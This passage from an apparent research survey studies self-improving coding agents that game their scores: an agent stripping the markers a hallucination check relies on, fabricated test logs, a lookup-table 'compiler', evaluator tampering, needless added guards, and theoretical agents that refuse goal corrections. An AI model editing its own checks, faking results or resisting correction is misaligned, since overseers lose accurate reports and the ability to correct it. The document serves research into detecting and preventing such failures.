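The underlying language model stays fixed in all four. The limits on editing are less clear for the DGM than the table suggests. The paper's ethics statement limits self-modification to the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", but does not specify which parts of the evaluation that includes.

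The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems related to the DGM. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is. That could expose a version that scored well by luck, but not a tampering edit that also raises the descendants' scores. Live-SWE-Agent edits its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

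An agent can benefit from being able to edit its own improvement procedure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran Hyperagents on two kinds of task, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then applied the evolved improvement code to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced graders that scored 0.62 on held-out problems, while the original improvement code produced graders that scored 0. A flaw in the improvement code could also carry over to new tasks.

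The evolved code included a performance tracker and a memory file that later versions consulted before making changes. The agent could edit these records but not the official evaluator, so a false entry could misdirect later edits without changing the official score. The records also helped expose a fault in one version, which was accepting 99 percent of papers with an accuracy of 49 percent. It corrected this and reached 63 percent. If a later edit had broken the check that exposed the fault, the warning would have been lost too.

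An agent can also raise its score without cheating or getting much better at the task, as happened in paper review. The first agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the best later agents reached a median of 0.71. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain came from learning the format. Since accepting nearly every paper was right about half the time, the gain in judgement was probably closer to 0.20 than to 0.71.

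One experiment let the newest Hyperagent choose the parents too. Starting from random choice, the agents reinvented standard search methods and added bonuses for promising but neglected versions. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the researchers' rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the new rules gave a bonus to recent versions, which is a reasonable way to search but also favours the version doing the choosing.

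Even a fixed selection rule is vulnerable to a false score. The researchers' rule for Hyperagents compares each version's score with the average of the top three. Suppose the top three versions each score 50 percent and none has produced a new version yet. If one of them fakes a score of 100 percent, it becomes about six times as likely to be chosen as either of the others, partly because its false score raises the average they are compared with.

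### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the DGM on two coding benchmarks: SWE-bench, where an agent must fix real problems reported in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, and from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on 50 Polyglot tasks.

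Many of the edits were clearly useful. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but a later version could replace a single passage. Other edits made the agent try a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

Part of the measured gain came from fitting the 50 tasks that guided the search. Scores rose 24 points on those tasks but 16.5 points on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some shrinkage is normal when a search keeps the highest of many scores.

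The agents also did better on benchmarks they had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from the original agent's 20.0 percent. A change that only tampered with one benchmark's scoring would probably not help on another.

Results with other language models were mixed. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The scaffold that was evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Most of the Polyglot gain seems to have been specific to o3-mini, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe these improvements as general.

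### The version that removed the markers

The DGM's best-known case of gaming comes from a separate experiment, which tried to stop the agent from making up tool results. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it had run no tests but produced a log of six software tests, all passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained why such a short time was to be expected.

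The web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, explains that these fake logs became part of the agent's context. The agent then treated its code changes as tested. A fake log could not by itself raise a SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code. So although the page presents this as reward function hacking, it is better described as a fault that the researchers then tried to remove by scoring the DGM on it.

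Each real tool call added special markers to the log so that fake calls could be detected. If the model later imitated a tool call in plain text, it would tend to copy the markers too. A checking program searched the model's text for markers and counted any it found as hallucinations.

Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding detected hallucinations. If none were detected, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

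The loop ran for 150 rounds, and one version, node 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting text that described a tool call that never happened. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as a partial solution without gaming. Deleting the text stops the agent from relying on a fake result, but it also removes what the check was meant to detect.

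Another version, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. It replaced the markers in the log with ordinary labelled fields, despite instructions not to change them. A comment in the new code describes this as using a structured format instead of text markers, which makes it look like routine tidying. The model could no longer copy the markers, so the check found none, but the change did not fix the fake tool calls.

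Let $q$ be the probability that the model fakes a tool call, and $c$ the probability that a fake contains a marker. Ignoring false alarms, the check detects a fake with probability

$$q \times c.$$

The researchers wanted to reduce $q$, but node 114 reduced $c$ to zero. The two changes had the same effect on the score because the check treated the absence of markers as proof that nothing was wrong.

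The researchers hid the checking code while the agent was editing itself, after finding that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the code. The agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, but it could not read how the score used them. Its edit broke those instructions, but doesn't show that the agent was trying to defeat the check.

Sakana AI says the DGM's record of every code change made the problem easy to catch. The perfect score gave no sign of the problem, so someone had to compare node 114's code with its parent's to see that the markers were gone.

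The set-up makes it very unlikely that this affected the headline results, though neither the paper nor the web page explicitly addresses the question. The markers belonged to a separate run with its own scoring rule, while the SWE-bench and Polyglot figures came from the benchmarks' tests of finished code. There may still have been other tampering in the main runs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in them, but when Wang, Zhang and Shao later used a language model to audit the released runs, it flagged tampering in runs from all four systems in the table.

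### What changes when later versions inherit the edit

Programs passed tests without doing the intended task long before language models could write code. GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to it, once had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved program that deleted the files containing the target output. With those files missing, the grader gave perfect scores to that program and the rest of the population.

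Sakana AI's AI Scientist, released in 2024, used language models to carry out machine-learning research. When an experiment took too long, the system changed the code to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiment faster.

The empty list passed because the test was loose, while the deleted files and the longer time limit changed the test conditions. All three involved code edits, so editing code to get a better score is not new. In a self-improvement loop, however, the edited program also becomes the starting point for later ones. If node 114 had become a parent, its children would have started with a check that could not detect a fake tool call. With $c$ at zero, the check gives the same result whether $q$ is 1 percent or 90 percent. The loop could not favour versions that faked fewer calls, and a change that caused more fake calls would not lower the score.

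The loop is also less likely to repair such an edit than an ordinary bug. The DGM selects what to improve from logs of failed tasks, and an edit that hides failures removes the evidence that would have prompted a repair. Later code may also depend on the edit. For example, if several generations of tools read node 114's new log format, restoring the old markers could break them.

Inherited edits can persist for most of a run. In the released runs of the DGM and Hyperagents, which lasted 80 to 100 rounds, Wang, Zhang and Shao traced some of the suspected tampering in the final agents back to the first ten rounds. The auditor may have been wrong about some of these edits, but the loops did not remove them in the many rounds that followed.

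Discarding every version that scores below its parent would remove some bad edits, but it would also have removed ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the best score was 23 percent, compared with 50 percent with the archive. Always choosing the highest scorer as the parent gave 39.7 percent.

### Repairs for failures that never happened

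A loop can also make the opposite mistake of repairing a problem that doesn't exist. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple board game. Language models read game records and chose which guards to add to a player's scaffold. One guard blocked illegal castling, a move that the game's ordinary move generator could not produce. Every record marked each move as legal or illegal, so a program could check whether a guard was needed.

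The five models behaved sensibly in the clear cases. They added the guard in all 60 runs where the researchers had inserted real castling violations, and never added it when every move was legal and the games had no notable pattern.

The researchers then used games in which every move was still legal, but some moves happened to repeat a square. The models added the castling guard in 15 of 60 runs, often claiming that the repeated moves broke a special rule. There was no such rule, though chess does have a rule about repeated positions. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the average is weak evidence about models in general.

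This happened in a single proposal only when three conditions held. The pattern had to resemble a familiar game rule, since other patterns, such as moves along a fixed diagonal, never triggered the guard. The instructions had to state that the games contained failures, and the model had to have no indication that its list of rules was complete. Changing any one of these conditions reduced the rate to zero.

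Repeated rounds weakened that protection. The loop kept any change that did not lower the score and never removed a guard. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 runs had acquired the unnecessary guard. The instructions no longer mentioned failures, and each prompt showed that the current scaffold already had a perfect score. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute these guards to the loop, which repeatedly prompted the models for additions.

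If the chance of adding the guard is $q$ in each round, the chance of having it after $k$ rounds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

The measured average was about 5 percent per round, which gives 19 percent after four rounds and would give 64 percent after twenty if the rate held steady. But seven of the eleven runs acquired the guard in the second round and only one in the fourth, so the twenty-round figure is probably too high.

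A stricter loop, which accepted only changes that raised the score, still accepted the guard in 2 of 60 runs that also contained real failures. In those two runs, the model proposed the guard together with useful ones, and the loop accepted the whole set because the score rose. A loop like this could also accept a tampering edit if the model bundled it with a real improvement.

The unnecessary guard raised no score and blocked no legal move, so it was not specification gaming. But Shah and Kathrotia note that needless restrictions slow an agent down and clutter its context, and every extra guard is more code for a reviewer to read. The experiment's main loop also had no way to remove anything, which made it easy for guards to become permanent. When the researchers gave models a second look and let them delete guards, they removed the unnecessary one 88 percent of the time.

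## How common is gaming in self-modifying agents, and does design freedom cause it?

The cases so far show that agents which rewrite their own scaffolds sometimes game their scores, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure this by inspecting the agents' code changes for tampering, or by comparing an agent's proxy score with its result on a more realistic test that the agent never saw. Both methods give high estimates but count some things that are not gaming.

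### An audit of code changes

Wang, Zhang and Shao made the most direct count of tampering by having a language model read the code changes that five systems had produced. They labeled each case by the affected code's role in the loop (execution, evaluation, recording, selection or propagation to later rounds) and by which of seven obligations the edit broke. The table lists the obligations with illustrative examples.

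| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counting any answer in the right format as correct |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving 1.0 in place of the measured accuracy |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | Skipping a required retest before accepting a version |
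| Access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | Reading the hidden answers |
| Protected artefacts | A protected file or state keeps its contents | Rewriting a test file |
| Provenance | Each item carries the right source, run and version | Filing a parent's score under its child's name |
| Completeness | Every required item is present when a judgement is made | Leaving crashed runs out of an average |

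Real code changes have no verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao tested possible auditors on planted edits. They took recorded changes from AFlow, the DGM and Hyperagents, and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Since Sol wrote both, an auditor could not recognise the tampering by its style.

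When the researchers pointed to particular lines and asked whether those lines were tampering, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4 percent of the time, GPT 5.6 Luna 89.6 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 56.0 percent, which is little better than guessing. The models had more trouble when they had to search a whole change for tampering. Luna found 74.9 percent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the planted harmless edits. Sol found 86.7 percent and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent, at about 30 times Luna's cost.

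Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna to audit the real runs. The audit covered the four self-improving systems already described and ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their task workspaces but not their own scaffold.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recorded |
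| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

An iteration is one round of changes, and the last column is an average over runs. The totals imply that Luna read about 450 iterations of Hyperagents, 115 to 141 each of ADAS, AFlow and the DGM, and 54 of ScientistOne.

### How far to trust the rates

A low error rate per edit can produce a high error rate per iteration. Suppose an iteration contains ten ordinary edits, none of them tampering, and Luna wrongly flags each one with an independent chance of 6.3 percent. The chance that it flags at least one is

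$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48,$$

so Luna would report tampering in almost half of all clean iterations. With only three ordinary edits per iteration, the same sum gives 18 percent, which is AFlow's entire rate.

Independent false alarms are a weaker explanation for ADAS. They would reach its rate of 84.6 percent only if each iteration had about 29 ordinary edits, and they would then produce 1.8 findings per iteration instead of the 1.12 that Luna reported. But the false alarms may not be independent. If the ADAS meta agent had a harmless habit that Luna wrongly flagged, most iterations would have about one finding. A real fault that the meta agent kept repeating would produce the same pattern.

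The 6.3 percent false-alarm rate may also be wrong for ordinary edits. These might cause fewer false alarms, because each planted harmless edit sat where a tampering edit could go, whereas much of a real change consists of prompts and tools that have little to do with scoring. They might also cause more, because Sol wrote its harmless edits to respect the relevant obligation, while a real agent may write clumsy code whose effects are hard to judge. The test could not settle this, because nobody knew the right answer for the agent's own code around the planted edits, and so false alarms were counted only on the planted edits themselves.

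Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table. Wang, Zhang and Shao checked a sample of its real findings by hand, but the rates include every finding, whether or not they confirmed it.

Even a correct finding does not prove that the agent meant to cheat or that its score rose, because the definitions require neither. For example, a bug that files a log under the wrong version number breaks provenance but may not benefit the agent. Provenance accounts for 48 percent of the findings in AFlow, and evaluation accounts for 59 percent in Hyperagents. The agent in Hyperagents could not edit the official evaluator, so many of its evaluation findings presumably concern its own checks and performance trackers.

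These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall rates. Luna gave the right role for 40.2 percent of the planted tampering edits and the right obligation for 46.0 percent, counting the edits it missed as wrong. For the edits it found, it got the role right only a little over half the time.

Findings can build up in the final best agents even if selection doesn't favour tampering. False alarms persist in a lineage just as real faults do, because nothing in the loop selects against harmless code that Luna flags. At the average rates in the table, six successive versions of Hyperagents would collect about 5.6 findings, and three of the DGM about 3.5, close to the totals in their best agents. Showing that tampering helped versions survive would require comparing the surviving lineages with the abandoned ones.

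### Gains that disappear under a better test

The other way to measure gaming is to test what the agent produces. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of the study that became *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), used two sets of tasks. Despite the title, its agents repeatedly edited other programs rather than their own scaffolds.

On 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the real score was the speed of a full training program that used the kernel. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the proxy score was based on a few test cases and the real score on the full set. Agents improved the proxy score without improving the real score in 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent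 on ALE-Bench.

Some of these cases could be honest improvements that were too small to matter. If a kernel takes up 1 percent of training time and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.99 + 0.01/1.2} \approx 1.0017.$$

Ordinary variation in timing could hide a gain of less than 0.2 percent, and the study would then count the kernel as reward hacking. It also counted kernels that failed the real test, though a kernel that works alone but breaks a training program may just contain a bug.

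The problem grew with more search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the legitimate improvements early, so later steps increasingly select exploits. When they asked agents to review their progress for exploits whenever the proxy score improved, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

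The later benchmark asks agents to build 30 whole programs, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combine those features in ways that the written specification already requires, and Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the two pass rates. The gap was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

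One agent, asked to write a C compiler, exploited the visible tests by running them through an existing compiler and storing the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the answers, passing 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search rejected it because the lookup table scored higher.

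Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not use columns from a joined table. This fits a broad definition of specification gaming, since the program scored well without doing its job, but it can happen without any attempt to exploit the tests. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The program will pass 95 percent of the single-feature tests but only 81 percent of tests that combine four features, a gap of about 14 points.

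Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 14.5 points in a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision before anyone ran it on this benchmark. The compiler had passed a different, well-known test suite that contains only valid programs, and its main fault was accepting invalid ones. Nobody had optimised it against the benchmark's visible tests, so a gap this large can arise without gaming those tests.

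Adding tests does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Agents that edit scaffolds may also score highly because they get several attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, checked this on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. With the original scaffold, three models solved an average of 67.6 percent of tasks in one attempt. Five rounds of scaffold editing, guided by the tasks' own tests, raised this to 69.7 percent. Keeping the original scaffold and picking the best of five attempts gave 82.0 percent.

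They then let the models improve the scaffold on one set of tasks and measured it on 34 others. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after. This is evidence of overfitting, which can happen without tampering and means that the edits suited the particular tasks used in the search. The DGM's edits did help on benchmarks it had not evolved on, perhaps because its first scaffold was so limited that many generally useful improvements remained. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve.

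### Why the cause is hard to isolate

A high rate of gaming among self-modifying agents would not show that the freedom to self-modify caused it. Let $h(D, n, m, a)$ be the share of runs with gaming, where $D$ is the range of designs allowed, $n$ the amount of search, $m$ the model, and $a$ its access to the grader. The effect of widening the range from $D_0$ to $D_1$ is

$$h(D_1, n, m, a) - h(D_0, n, m, a).$$

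Several of these factors usually change together. A system that can edit more of its code often also uses a newer model, runs for more rounds and can reach more of the code that scores it.

In the audit, ADAS had the highest rate of findings and AFlow the lowest, although both give the search much less to edit than Hyperagents does. The systems also differ in their models, tasks and amount of code per iteration, so these rates don't show what effect, if any, design freedom has.

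### More search, with the same design

Search alone can uncover an existing exploit. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character deep in NetHack's dungeon. The game rewarded the agent only when it succeeded, which gave it little to learn from. The researchers therefore had a language model compare pairs of game messages, and turned its preferences into an extra reward for events that looked like progress.

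The agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games but almost never left the first level. It learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. It then had to survive near another monster without attacking it. Hallucination changes how monsters appear, and when that monster looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as done.

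An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not find this trick, although it had the same character, the same actions and the same flawed success check. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' explanation that the extra reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. The extra reward also affected the direction of the search. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

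More search does not always lead to more gaming. In the full *SpecBench* experiments, the typical gap stayed fairly flat under one search method and grew under two others. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking fell as the scaffold evolved.

### Stronger models and access to the grader

The effect of model ability depends on how researchers measure gaming. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, partly because they were better at making features work together. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) excluded honest failures from its measure by changing coding tests to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so ability cannot be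 the only influence. Training also matters, as Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggested.

*ImpossibleBench* also varied the agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks and models the same. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, as expected, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them had a smaller effect, because they could still write code that recognised particular test cases. By comparison, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate only from 33 to 38 percent. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting file access alone reduced exploits from 6.5 to 4.1 percent.

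*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests tampering more directly. Agents were told to improve a test score by editing code that trained small machine-learning models. In some runs, they could also edit the program that calculated the score. In others, the researchers calculated it with an untouched copy of the program stored elsewhere. The runs otherwise used the same tasks, language models and agents.

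In Atinafu and Cohen's study, agents that were not told to cheat successfully tampered with the score in half of the runs where they could edit the evaluator. They never succeeded when the researchers scored the run with a separate copy of the evaluator, because changes to the agent's copy could no longer affect the result. The 50 percent figure combines equal numbers of runs from two kinds of agent, so one kind could have tampered every time and the other never. The researchers used small models, including TinyLlama, and the agents did not modify themselves.

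Even so, the experiment isolates one way in which design freedom can cause gaming. If the editable code includes the evaluator, an agent can raise its score with an edit that would otherwise have no effect. The experiment does not settle whether agents would game more if they could rewrite everything except the evaluator.

### More options, with the same grader

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to vary the possible causes one at a time. They trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic and diabetes treatment, with nine flawed proxy rewards. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small models merged into the traffic, but larger models stopped the car before it could merge, which kept the highway traffic moving fast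 and left the car's passengers stuck.

As the models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of these falls came with a sudden change in behaviour. In an Atari game, longer training with a fixed proxy first improved the true reward and then reduced it.

Pan and colleagues' closest test of design freedom varied how precisely an agent could control a car. They rounded its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ keeps every old option and adds new ones between them, much as a wider design space includes the old designs. With the model size fixed, finer control left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward, which supports the idea that extra options alone can do harm. However, this is a single experiment, and it added finer versions of an existing action rather than new bodies, tools or code. The researchers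 also group action space size, model size and training time as "optimization power", so their overall conclusion about more powerful agents does not separate the effects of freedom and search.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues come closest to varying only what an agent may edit. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player must discover. In one condition, the scaffold was fixed. In a second, the agent could edit only its memory, and in a third it could also edit its skills, tools and hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points). For each model, the 25 games, the scoring rule and the limit of 2,000 actions stayed the same across conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed scaffold, 59.3 with editable memory and 77.5 with the full range of edits. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions.

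Some of these large gains were legitimate, since the agents wrote useful tools for comparing successive images and marking routes. But the experiment measured only scores and did not track gaming. No published study seems to vary only the editable part of an agent's design and count how often the agent games its task. Researchers could get a first estimate by replaying the games from all three conditions and checking how many of the extra wins relied on a bug or a loophole in the rules.

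## Would a rational agent, or a proof requirement, prevent harmful self-modification?

An agent that understood its own goal might refuse any change that would make it worse at achieving that goal. We cannot tell from most theories of rational choice whether it would. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models separate the agent cleanly from its environment, so it never has to reason about its own parts. Some theorists have modeled agents that can modify their own code and worked out what an ideal one would do. Others would let an agent change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Under strong assumptions, either kind of agent avoids changes that are harmful by its own measure, but it can still game that measure.

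### How an agent values a change to its own goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can change itself. At every step, the agent picks an ordinary action and the utility function that its next version will use. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. The agent aims for a high total of these numbers, with each step counting for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's abilities by letting it make any change to itself at any time.

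Let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$, $u_k$ the utility function in force at that step, and $\pi_k$ the policy in force. At step $t$, the agent could value its future in any of these ways:

$$V^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t, \pi_{t+1}, \dots}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

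A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that its current policy will choose every action even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that modifying itself will change how it behaves.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, honest play earns 0.6 per game on average, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Playing honestly forever is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. After the change, the agent would no longer care about winning, and its careless moves would earn only 0.1 per game by the original function. If it plays one last good game while making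 the change, the realistic value of making the change is $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.5$.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident. The realistic agent is the safe one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally, judged by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse after some observation the agent might receive, adopting it would lower expected utility, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

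*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, but the proof was for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 result also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

The result depends on the agent knowing what each modification would do and starting with an exactly optimal policy. Its observations must also not depend on the modifications, and its utility function must neither reward nor punish them.

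A self-improvement loop can act like a hedonistic agent even if nobody designed it to. If an edit can change the grader, the loop scores the new version with the new grader, much as the hedonistic agent scores its future with $u_{k+1}$. Atinafu and Cohen's separate copy of the evaluator works more like $u_t$.

### An agent that protects its mistakes

The theorem measures success by the agent's original utility function. If that function is a flawed proxy, the realistic agent will protect the flaw.

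Suppose a realistic agent in the falling-pole example can choose its own body, and its utility depends on the average speed of its centre of mass over ten seconds. A 40-metre pole averages 2 metres per second by falling over and a walker averages 1, so the agent chooses the pole. Its designers then offer it a better utility function, based on how far its feet travel. The agent predicts that it would walk if it accepted, which scores only 1 under its present function, so it refuses. Choosing the pole left the utility function unchanged, so it was not a forbidden self-modification.

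Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem also does not rule out tampering with the grader. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, reprogramming the chessboard to report a win every time gives it a utility of 10, compared with 6 for honest play.

Protecting the original utility function can have other side effects. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal over time may modify itself to stop learning, because what it learns would change the function. An agent that sometimes tries unpromising actions to gain information may remove that habit because it lowers expected utility.

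### Tracing the incentive to tamper

An agent would be easier to correct if it had no reason to influence its own reward function. In their 2021 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues search for such agents using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, circles everything else, and arrows cause and effect. The agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards, so a missing path rules out an incentive. An existing path shows only that there may be one.

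Their main example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The designers want diamonds to count as $+1$ and rocks as $-1$, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip either value itself by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both values to $+1$ and collects all the diamonds and rocks. The diagram shows this as a path from the agent's action through the later values of $\theta$ to the reward.

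One way to remove that path is to have the agent score all future states with its current reward function. An agent planning at time $k$ then maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world. But an agent that also predicts how a correction would change its later behaviour still avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, as the realistic agent does.

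The problem disappears if the agent plans as though its present reward function will guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or change the values, so the user's correction takes effect and the agent collects diamonds. This agent closely resembles the ignorant agent from 2016, whose indifference put it at risk of damaging itself. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

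Designers can also have the agent treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. This works only if the designers correctly describe how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants.

In a variant of the grid world, the agent can tamper with the information that the reward function receives. It can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and the reward function counts them. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees, since an agent that added fake diamonds would know they weren't real. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could game it by entering a belief state that the reward function misinterprets.

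These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption can easily fail in a self-improvement loop, where the scoring code may also determine which version survives. Even when it holds, the results rule out only tampering. For example, an agent rewarded for moving its centre of mass quickly could choose a pole as its body and fall over. Its centre of mass really would move fast, so this would not be tampering.

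### Changing only after a proof

The idea of judging changes by the present goal goes back at least to the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for some moment $t_1$, that

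$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at } t_1),$$

where $u$ is the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The machine makes the change only if it finds such a proof.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose its current program is worth 100 and a rewrite is worth 105. If further searching would soon lead to a rewrite worth 110, even after allowing for the delay, switching now is not the better choice, and the machine cannot prove that it is. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would allow a proof of anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

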